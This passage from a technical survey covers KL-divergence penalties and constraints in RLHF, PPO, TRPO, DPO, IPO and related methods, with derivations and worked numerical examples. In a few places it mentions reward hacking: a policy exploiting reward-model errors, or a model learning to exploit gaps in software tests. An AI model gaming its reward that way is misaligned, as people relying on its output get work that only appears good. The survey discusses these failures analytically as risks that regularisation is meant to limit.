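Noise in the measured divergence can also change $\beta$ when the policy is exactly on target, because an overestimate raises $\beta$ and an underestimate lowers it. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and uses a second network to predict the result, so those predictions are out of date whenever $\beta$ has just changed. The noise is smaller in larger batches. If the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of 4 nats, the average over 1,024 responses has a standard error of 0.125 nats, less than 2% of an 8-nat target. Zhu and colleagues generated 64 responses at a time, which would give a standard error of 0.5 nats, or 6%. Both are small compared with the 20%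 at which the controller clips the error.

Delay therefore seems the more likely cause, but the evidence is weak. The ablation used one random seed. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller, and PPO was more stable with larger models.

Their own method does without feedback. It keeps $\beta$ fixed and trains the network's log-probabilities directly towards those of the Gibbs policy, by minimising the squared difference

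$$\big(\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)-A(s,a)/\beta\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that token is than the policy's average choice. The formula leaves out the normalising term $\ln Z$, which Zhu and colleagues argue is close to zero. On a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method earned more reward than PPO at three model sizes, with three seeds each. It controlled the divergence about as well as PPO or better at the two smaller sizes, and slightly worse at 6 billion parameters. The fixed coefficient $\beta$ still needed tuning, and Zhu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training for a different model with 7 billion parameters.

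### A published rule that runs backwards

The sign of the feedback matters more than its speed. In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) train a video generator with a KL penalty and interpret its coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier. Their printed rule averages the last ten divergence measurements. It weakens the penalty, multiplying the coefficient by 0.9, when the average is more than 1.5 times the target, and strengthens it, multiplying by 1.1, when the average is less than half the target.

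This is the reverse of a dual step, because it lowers the penalty on divergence when the divergence is too large. A misprint in the formula alone wouldn't account for this, because the accompanying text also describes the controller as relaxing the constraint when the divergence is much too large. In the two-response example, starting again from $\beta=0.5$ with a target of 0.111 nats, the printed rule lowers $\beta$ to 0.45, and the divergence grows from 0.328 to 0.373 nats. Each further step lowers $\beta$ again until it reaches the smallest value that the rule allows, which Zheng and colleagues set at $10^{-7}$.

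A second oddity in the printed loss is that it subtracts the KL term. Since training minimises the loss, this would reward divergence rather than penalise it. Only the code can show which signs the experiments used.

The answer may not affect the main results. The coefficient rises on a fixed schedule from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ over the first 100 steps, and only then does the feedback rule start to adjust it. Zheng and colleagues' user study compared videos from iteration 100, so the feedback rule had apparently not yet had any effect. But anyone who copies the rule as printed will get a controller that drives the policy away from its target.

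### The multiplier as an inverse step size

Limits on single updates exist because the training algorithm estimates an update's benefit from responses that the old policy produced, and this estimate becomes unreliable once the new policy behaves very differently. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 method, therefore searches for the update with the highest estimated benefit that keeps the new policy within a small KL distance $\delta$ of the old one.

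For a small change in the parameters, the expected reward rises along a straight line, but the divergence follows a curve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, a method for training with less memory, give a clear derivation of the curve. Let $p_v$ be the current probability of token $v$ and $p_v(\alpha)$ its probability after a fraction $\alpha$ of the update. The divergence is

$$\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{p_v(\alpha)}$$

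At $\alpha=0$ this is zero. Its slope there is minus the sum of the rates at which the probabilities change, which is also zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The first term that survives is the one in $\alpha^2$, so halving an update cuts its divergence to a quarter. (The formula averages under the old policy rather than the new one, but for small updates the two directions agree.)

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the expected reward, and $F$ the matrix that describes how quickly the divergence curves in each direction, known as the Fisher information matrix. The best update solves

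$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\delta$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is $g^\top\Delta-\lambda(\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta-\delta)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $g=\lambda F\Delta$, and therefore

$$\Delta=\frac1\lambda\,F^{-1}g$$

The vector $F^{-1}g$ fixes the direction, and $1/\lambda$ is the step size. Substituting this update back into the limit gives the multiplier:

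$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{g^\top F^{-1}g}{2\delta}}$$

A limit four times as large halves the multiplier and doubles the step.

The two-response example has a single parameter, the log-odds of the better response. At 50/50, $g$ and $F$ are both 0.25. A limit of 0.00125 nats gives $\lambda=\sqrt{0.25/0.0025}=10$ and a step of 0.1, which moves the policy to about 52.5/47.5 and raises the expected reward by 0.025. The multiplier is again the rate at which a slightly looser limit would add reward, here 10 per nat.

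Relative entropy policy search (REPS) and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) solve a similar problem without the straight-line approximation. Both use the Gibbs formula with the previous policy as the reference, and find the multiplier by minimising the dual function on the latest data. In the example, a multiplier of 10 adds a tenth of the reward difference to the log-odds, which is the same step of 0.1. For a neural network, the Gibbs formula gives only target probabilities, so MPO must then fit the network to them. TRPO computes the parameter change directly, but it must work with $F$, which has billions of rows and columns for a large model.

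### Clipping probabilities and projecting them

PPO became the standard partly because it avoids this computation. It looks at one token at a time and takes the ratio $w$ between the token's new and old probabilities. With the advantage $A$ and a clipping range $c$, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

When a token is better than average and its probability has grown by a factor of $1+c$, the expression stops increasing, so the token contributes no gradient. Updates for other tokens can still push its probability past the limit.

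The clip is also a poor substitute for a KL limit, because it tightly restricts new behaviour but barely stops a policy from becoming certain of what it already does. With $c=0.2$, a common choice, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise to only 0.0012 before the clip takes effect, a divergence of about 0.00002 nats. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 0.999 without reaching the clip, since the ratio is only 1.11, yet the divergence is about 0.1 nats, roughly 5,000 times as large.

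Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace the clip with an actual KL limit on every token. Their method lets the network propose new probabilities $\tilde\pi$ for the next token and then finds the nearest distribution that satisfies the limit:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\delta$$

Adding $\lambda$ times the excess and collecting the logarithms, as in the derivation of the Gibbs policy, gives a weighted geometric average of the old and proposed probabilities:

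$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(v)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\;\tilde\pi(v)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

A multiplier of zero leaves the proposal alone, and a large one returns almost to the old policy. Substituting this solution back gives a dual function of one variable, which this time is to be maximised because the original problem is a minimisation:

$$-(1+\lambda)\ln\sum_v\pi_{\text{old}}(v)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\,\tilde\pi(v)^{1/(1+\lambda)}-\lambda\delta$$

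The dual function's slope with respect to the multiplier is the projected policy's divergence from the old policy minus $\delta$, so the best multiplier is the one that makes this divergence equal $\delta$.

Suppose the old probabilities of two tokens are 50/50 and the network proposes 88/12, a divergence of 0.328 nats. If the limit is 0.111 nats, the optimal multiplier is $\lambda=1$. The projection then halves the proposal's log-odds from 2 to 1, which gives probabilities of 73/27. The dual function at $\lambda=1$ is 0.083, equal to the divergence of 73/27 from 88/12, so there is no duality gap.

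Solving for $\lambda$ at every token of every response would be impractical without shortcuts. Becker and colleagues search for $\lambda$ by repeatedly narrowing an interval, and they skip the vast majority of tokens because these already satisfy the limit. One of their models has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, but the 5 to 10 most likely usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so the method ignores most of the rest. It also differentiates through the solution for $\lambda$, so a token that reaches the limit still contributes to learning, which it would not do under PPO's clip.

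The limit applies to the projected probabilities, but the network generates the next batch of text from its own probabilities. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the network towards the projection. This makes large deviations unlikely but doesn't rule them out, so even here the KL limit is partly soft.

In experiments, replacing the clip with the projection raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematical problems and 7 to 18 points on programming problems. The gains in mathematics held across five variants of the training algorithm and several families of models, including some models that failed to train at all with clipping. This is good evidence that clipping hurts performance. It is less clear how much of the gain carries over to RLHF, because the rewards in these experiments came from checking answers rather than from a reward model. A reward model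 can be wrong, and a better optimiser may find its mistakes faster.

### Scaling the whole update

Zhang and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They mainly aim to save memory by compressing gradients, and they let an ordinary optimiser choose the direction of each update. Before applying the update, they predict the divergence it would cause and adjust its length.

The prediction uses the quadratic formula. For a sample of positions in the text, they work out how fast each possible next token's score would change. Adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, so only the spread of the changes counts. The predicted divergence $q$ of the full update is half the variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities and averaged over positions (with a further factor when the sampling temperature isn't 1). They then multiply the update by

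$$\alpha=\min\left\{\alpha_{\max},\;\sqrt{\delta/q}\right\}$$

If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and an update raises one token's score by 0.2, the variance of the score change is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.005. With a limit of 0.00125 nats, $q is four times too large. Because $q$ scales with the square of the update, the rule halves the update, and the log-odds move by 0.1. TRPO would take the same step here because one parameter leaves only one line to move along. In a real model, TRPO would also change the direction of the update to get more reward per nat.

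The rule can lengthen an update as well as shorten it, up to the cap $\alpha_{\max}$. When the cap allows, the rule lengthens small updates until they reach the limit, so even a weak or noisy gradient produces a full-sized step. The reference budget has the same weakness when reward differences are tiny.

Zhang and colleagues compared four settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, with two seeds each, and averaged the test scores from steps 700 to 800:

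| Limit on each update (nats per token) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No KL control | 70.30% |
| 0.0015 throughout | 63.43% |
| 0.00015 throughout | 71.03% |
| Falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 | 71.47% |

The loose limit did much worse than no KL control, probably because it let the updates become too large. The run without KL control still kept every update at a fixed size relative to the weights. The two tighter limits beat that run by about a point, but this is weak evidence with two seeds, and Zhang and colleagues say the results don't establish that KL control is necessary for stability. The comparison does show that a badly chosen KL limit can be worse than a crude limit on the size of the weights' change.

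### Speed and destination

Small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change. By the quadratic formula for divergence, ten equal updates in one direction produce a hundred times the divergence of one. If the ten updates go in unrelated directions, the total is the sum of their individual divergences, or ten times that of one.

Zhang and colleagues' tightest limit is 0.00002 nats per token per update. A hundred updates at that limit move the policy 0.002 nats per token from its starting point if their directions are unrelated, and 0.2 if they all point in the same direction. For a response of 500 tokens, that is 1 nat or 100 nats. The larger change is plausible because a reward that consistently favours one kind of response pushes the updates in similar directions.

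Using both penalties at once fixes this, and the dual method shows how they divide the work. Charge $\beta$ per nat of divergence from the reference and $\lambda$ per nat of divergence from the previous policy. The best next policy for a prompt is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}\;e^{r/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

In the two-response example, the new log-odds are $(1+\lambda z)/(\beta+\lambda)$, where $z$ is the old value. With $\beta=0$ and $\lambda=10$, every update adds 0.1 and the process never stops. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=9$, the first update is the same size, but the later ones shrink and the log-odds settle at 1. The probability of the better response develops as follows:

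| Updates | Penalty on each update only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.657 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.731 |

The final policy under both penalties is the Gibbs policy for $\beta=1$, for any $\lambda$. The reference penalty determines this policy, while the update penalty affects only how quickly training reaches it. RLHF with PPO already has this structure, with the clip as a rough substitute for the update penalty.

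Zheng and colleagues make the same division, which they describe as control of position and velocity. Their position term measures the policy's distance from a recent version of itself, which they replace every $N$ steps. As with the resets in *Scaling Up RL*, these replacements leave the total drift without a fixed limit.

The results are mixed and depend on the weights given to the three scores in the reward: visual quality, motion, and match with the prompt. With equal weights, the combined penalties gave an overall score of 0.22, about the same as a fixed-reference penalty, while training without a KL penalty reached 0.49. When the match with the prompt counted double, the combined penalties reached 0.81, a fixed-reference penalty 0.29, and training without a penalty −0.12. Adding a fixed-reference penalty to three competing methods also gave mixed results. It lowered all three overall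 scores under equal weights, but under the other weighting it raised one, lowered one, and barely changed the third. All these scores came from an automatic evaluator that also supplied the training reward, so a lower score doesn't prove that the videos were worse. The penalty may equally have kept the generator from exploiting the evaluator.

### Is the reference penalty still in use?

Lambert writes that the penalty is still the norm for training on human preferences, and that many alternatives have appeared in one generation of a model and disappeared in the next as developers simplified their methods. Becker and colleagues also describe the penalty as characteristic of preference-based training.

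Practice varies more when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Becker and colleagues' method has no fixed reference, and the developers of the reasoning models mentioned earlier either reset their reference or dropped the penalty. These examples don't show how common each choice is among the largest developers.

The main argument for the reference penalty is that a reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike those it learned from. This argument applies less when a program checks whether a sum is correct, because the program stays equally reliable as the style of the answer changes, though a model may still learn to exploit gaps in a set of software tests. Both kinds of training risk the loss of old skills, but InstructGPT's results on reading comprehension showed that the penalty does not dependably prevent it.

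A developer who does both kinds of training in separate stages can apply the penalty in only one of them. Lambert notes that the reference policy is sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The measured divergence then excludes changes from that earlier training.

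## What happens to the constraint in direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model that PPO needs and the constant supply of new responses for it to score. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the usual KL-penalised objective but train the language model directly on human comparisons, much as one would train a classifier. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The coefficient $\beta$ remains in DPO's loss, but nothing in the training measures or limits the policy's divergence from the reference.

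### Running the Gibbs formula backwards

The Gibbs formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_\beta(x)$$

In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the 73/27 policy has log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\ln Z = 0.62$ to each gives the original rewards, 1 and 0.

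For real text, nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. If $y^+$ is the response that a person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the difference in reward is $\beta h$, where

$$h=\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

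This margin $h$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The model's probability for the person's choice is $1/(1+e^{-\beta h})$, and DPO minimises the average of minus its logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{-\beta h})\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written as a log-ratio of this form, up to a constant for each prompt that changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

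Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta/(1+e^{\beta h})$. The weight is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### A scale without a budget

If people choose the better response 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at $\beta h=1$, so the margin $h$ is $1/\beta$. With a 50/50 reference, the policy is then 73/27 at $\beta=1$ and 88/12 at $\beta=0.5$, the same as in RLHF. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the $\beta$ in DPO comes from the Gibbs formula, although in the loss it only scales the margin. With enough labels for every pair of responses, DPO would recover the penalised optimum exactly.

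Real datasets cover only a few responses to each prompt, often just two, and the loss depends only on those. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, which DPO doesn't sample. Suppose the reference gives 45% to the chosen response, 45% to the rejected one and 10% to a third that nobody has compared with either. A policy that gives them 65.8%, 24.2% and 10% has a margin of 1, and so does one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. The two policies have the same loss, but the first diverges from the reference by 0.10 nats and the second by 1.77.

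*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that limiting the ratio between two responses doesn't limit either one's distance from the reference. The problem also occurs in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite earlier work in which DPO often left even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

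### When one response always wins

In 2023, Azar and colleagues identified a failure that occurs even with only two possible responses. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. At $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.313 for a margin of 1, 0.127 for a margin of 2 and 0.00005 for a margin of 10. At $\beta=10$, the same losses occur at margins a tenth as large. For any positive $\beta$, the loser's probability goes to zero and the divergence goes to 0.693 nats, the maximum possible in this example.

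RLHF has a similar problem, since unanimous choices also push the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores towards infinity. But developers stop fitting the reward model before they train the policy, so the difference is finite by then and a positive $\beta$ can balance it against divergence. DPO fits the reward and the policy together, so $\beta$ never has a finite reward to balance.

If people label each pair only once, every pair in the dataset is unanimous. Even with three independent labels per pair, all three would agree 28% of the time if 60% of people would choose a given response. The main protection is that a neural network can't adjust each pair separately, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's effect. A model large enough to memorise the labels loses much of this protection.

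Stopping early also keeps the margin finite, but it changes what $\beta$ does. Suppose the margin is the only parameter and plain gradient descent adjusts it with a step size of 0.1. For a response that always wins, the margin grows as follows:

| Steps | Margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Margin at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 21.8 | 6.9 |

After 10,000 steps the smaller $\beta$ has allowed the larger move, as it would in RLHF. After 100 steps the order is reversed, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. In a short run, then, $\beta$ acts partly as a learning rate. (Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, weaken this effect.)

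### A target for the margin

Azar and colleagues' own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a loss with a minimum at a finite margin. They start from a more general objective, which replaces the reward with a function $\Psi$ of the probability that a response beats an alternative. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution as the Gibbs policy with the average of $\Psi$ in place of the reward. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective is the ordinary RLHF one. The problem arises because the log-odds of a certain win are infinite. IPO instead sets $\Psi$ to the probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

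The resulting loss is $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$. For a response that always wins, the best margin is 0.5 at $\beta=1$, which moves a 50/50 reference to 62/38. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 5, or 99.3/0.7. If a response wins a fraction $p$ of its comparisons, the best margin is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$, so a 73% preference gives only 56/44 at $\beta=1$, where DPO gives 73/27. A value of $\beta$ that suits DPO therefore needn't suit IPO. (*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) puts $1/\beta$ in front of the penalty, so there a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.)

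The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in a synthetic test without a language model, DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO does less well on chatbot benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, IPO scored 20.4% and DPO 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a fixed set of alternatives and the score is corrected for length. Infinite margins may not be DPO's main problem at the usual length of training. IPO also constrains the third response in the earlier example no more than DPO does, because its loss depends on the same margin.

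### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue instead that the KL divergence is too weak to prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. They change one line of DPO to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. The ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. With the KL penalty alone, reward differences equal $\beta$ times differences in $\ln\rho$. With half the chi-squared divergence added to the KL term, they equal $\beta$ times differences in $\rho+\ln\rho$, so $\rho+\ln\rho$ replaces $\ln\rho$ in the loss.

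The KL penalty and the combined penalty are similar for small changes and very different for large ones. Suppose the reference gives two responses probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%. At $\beta=1$, raising the first to 50% requires its reward to be 6.9 higher than the other's under the KL penalty, and about 506 higher under the combined one. A few misleading labels can therefore no longer make a very rare response common. But the combined penalty's formula still contains the logarithm, so the probability of a response that always loses can still go to zero unless something caps the margin.

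Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the one policy it is meant to match, rather than every policy that training might reach. That is a strong guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset. The method still doesn't set a budget for policy change, because the developer chooses $\beta$ in advance here too.

### When the reference favours the wrong answer

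Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the reference policy is good enough. RLHF's best policy adds $\Delta r/\beta$ to the reference's log-odds between two responses, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, adding this term doesn't make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. They say DPO implicitly assumes that this never happens. When it does, the policy can lower its loss by favouring the chosen response more than the reference did, while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. They call the set of such policies the "undesirable solution space".

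Suppose the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 10% and the worse one 90%, with $\Delta r=1$ and $\beta=1$. The best RLHF policy raises the log-odds of the better response from −2.2 to −1.2, which gives it a probability of 23%. The policy still favours the worse response, so the assumption fails. DPO nevertheless reaches the same policy if it has many labels and 73% of them favour the better response, because its loss is then smallest at a margin of 1.

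To prove that the DPO and RLHF policies must differ, Yang and colleagues shift the RLHF policy towards the chosen response and show that the DPO loss falls. They count only the comparisons that this response won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward margin of 1 is rejected in 27% of comparisons, and the shift increases the DPO loss on each of those. Averaged over all comparisons, the loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665 when the policy's margin goes from 1 to 2. If every label favoured the same response, DPO would depart from RLHF however good the reference policy was. The equivalence breaks because of this unanimity, a problem Azar and colleagues describe.

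A bad reference can still slow DPO down. At $\beta=0.1$, if the reference's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are −47, training must raise the policy's log-odds by more than 47 before it favours the chosen response. By then the gradient for that pair has shrunk to about a fiftieth of its initial size.

Yang and colleagues found that their assumption failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with the Llama 3 model at $\beta=0.1$. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the rewards shifted the reference's log-odds by only 0.20 on average, while those log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. The probability of a whole response falls with every extra token, so a long good answer is usually less probable than a short bad one. If the reference's log-odds were unrelated to quality, the failure rate would be near 50%.

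Their repair, constrained preference optimisation, adds $\gamma$ times the average log-odds of chosen over rejected responses to the RLHF objective. Despite the name, this is a bonus of fixed weight, not a constraint whose multiplier responds to violations. In the loss it becomes an extra amount that $\beta h$ must exceed:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

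The formula can't apply to the raw probabilities of long responses. With the $\gamma$ of 0.25 used in the main experiments, it would give about $10^{86}$ for a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token. The experiments presumably use rescaled probabilities.

A second version does impose a constraint, requiring the log-odds of every chosen response to reach a set minimum. Each pair has its own multiplier, which is zero where the ordinary RLHF policy already meets the minimum. In the 10/90 example, a minimum of 0.5 gives 62/38. The size of the correction is unknown without a reward model, so Yang and colleagues calculate it as if $\Delta r$ were zero, which overshoots to about 82/18. They haven't yet tested this version experimentally. Both versions push the policy further from the reference than RLHF would, so neither restores the missing limit on divergence.

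The first version scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, it scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. Yang and colleagues also ran a more informative test with deliberately damaged references. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used the result as the reference. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and constrained preference optimisation scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. The extra margin seems to help when the reference starts out wrong, though the evidence comes from one model.

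### Changing β after training

Finding a good $\beta$ usually takes several training runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by combining the reference and a single trained model while generating text. The Gibbs policy for $\beta/m$ is a weighted geometric average of the reference and the Gibbs policy for $\beta$:

$$\pi_{\beta/m}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-m}\,\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{m}$$

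A weight $m$ of 0 gives the reference model, and a weight of 1 gives the trained model. In the two-response example, $m=2$ doubles the log-odds of the 73/27 policy, which gives 88/12, the correct policy for $\beta=0.5$.

The formula is exact for the probabilities of whole responses if the trained model is the Gibbs policy. Normalising over all responses is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. For the logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, they use $m$ times the trained model's logits plus $1-m$ times the reference's. This is only approximate, because the value of an early token depends on how the model will choose later ones, and that changes with $\beta$.

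Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with reference probability 0.5. After A, it continues in one of two equally likely ways, with rewards of 2 and 0. After B, there is one continuation, with a reward of 1. Starting from the Gibbs policy for $\beta=1$, mixing with $m=2$ should give the policy for $\beta=0.5$, which produces the best response 78% of the time. Mixing token by token produces it 69% of the time. The second token's probabilities are right, but the probability of A is too low because the method doesn't account for the new policy being more likely to produce the higher-reward continuation after A.

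The approximation worked well in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained a T5 model to summarise Reddit posts at $\beta=0.1$, used the approximation to imitate models trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at those values for comparison. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models generally performed alike, even for $m$ above 1, and the results from both showed that $\beta=0.1$ had been too strict. But very large weights can fail. When PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose, a weight of 2 reduced invented content, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

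Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising $\beta$ and then retraining only at that value. Mixing could also restore the budget that DPO dropped. A developer could sample responses at several weights, measure the divergence at each, and choose the weight at which the divergence equals $\varepsilon$. This searches for the multiplier without a new training run, but it finds the best policy for the budget only to the extent that the trained model resembles a Gibbs policy.

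### A different β for every comparison

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same mixture to adjust $\beta$ during training. The ε in the name of their method, ε-DPO, is a small fraction, written here as $u$, and not a divergence budget. For each pair, they estimate how the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one would change if $\beta$ were slightly lower, at $\beta/(1+u)$, or slightly higher, at $\beta/(1-u)$. If lowering $\beta$ would raise the log-odds and raising it would reduce them, the pair gets the lower value for that step. If the reverse holds, it gets the higher value, and otherwise $\beta$ stays the same. The batch's average $\beta$ becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO already computes both models' logits, so the rule needs no further passes through either model.

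With the exact mixture, the log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus $m$ times the margin $h$. The rule would then lower $\beta$ whenever $h$ is positive and raise it whenever $h$ is negative, so it responds to whether the policy has moved towards the label. Lee and colleagues introduce $\beta$ as the Lagrange multiplier of a trust region around the reference, but their rule contains no limit and doesn't measure divergence. A dual step raises $\beta$ when the policy moves too far from the reference, whereas under this rule $\beta$ tends to fall as the policy fits more of the labels. If $u$ is 0.01 and 70% of pairs get the lower value and 30% the higher one, $\beta$ drops by 0.4% per step and reaches about a seventh of its initial value after 500 steps.

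The method does well on benchmarks all the same. Lee and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models, trained them on comparisons of responses to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and report these win rates:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
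| IPO | 35.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 17.2% |

The figures for the other methods come from the SimPO paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. DPO's score for Llama 3 is also far from the 25.1% in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable. SimPO has no reference policy, yet it scores higher than DPO in every column and higher than ε-DPO in one. Staying close to a reference policy evidently doesn't in itself raise scores on these benchmarks.

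Lee and colleagues also compared win rates at equal divergence, which is more relevant to the constraint. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on dialogue data with four initial values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. At its best, ε-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO. It also had a higher win rate at a given divergence than TR-DPO, which regularly moves the reference towards the current policy. An automatic preference model judged the responses, so the result depends partly on that model's accuracy.

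## Does staying close to the reference keep the model close to what people want?

A policy can stay within its divergence limit while people come to like its responses less, because training measures their approval only through the reward model. The limit therefore protects true approval only under some assumption about the reward model's errors.

### What a KL limit guarantees if errors are bounded

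Suppose the reward is $r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is the score that matches people's real preferences and the error $e$ always lies between $-b$ and $b$. Moving from the reference policy to the trained one changes the average error on a prompt by

$$\sum_y\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\,e(x,y)\;\le\; b\sum_y\big|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big|\;\le\;2b\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

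The first step assumes the worst possible error on every response. The second is Pinsker's inequality, doubled because the absolute changes include both the probability that some responses gain and the equal amount that others lose. The same bound holds across many prompts if $K$ is the average divergence, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. True reward therefore rises by at least the gain measured by the reward model minus $2b\sqrt{K/2}$.

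The 73/27 policy in the two-response example has a divergence of 0.111 nats and a reported gain of 0.231. Under the bound, the average error can shift by at most $0.471b$, so true reward cannot have fallen if $b$ is below 0.49. This threshold is close to the best possible, because with $b=0.5$ both responses could have a true reward of 0.5, and training would have gained nothing.

The guarantee is uninformative from 2 nats on, because the bound there reaches $2b$, the most that the average error could shift. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats was far beyond that. Another common method, best-of-$n$, samples $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, which gives a divergence of about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 20 already exceeds 2 nats, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to 60,000 samples,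 or 10 nats.

Knowing more about the errors gives a better bound. The dual function bounds the average of any quantity under a budget, so the error can take the place of the reward. For every $\beta>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\;\le\;\beta K+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big]$$

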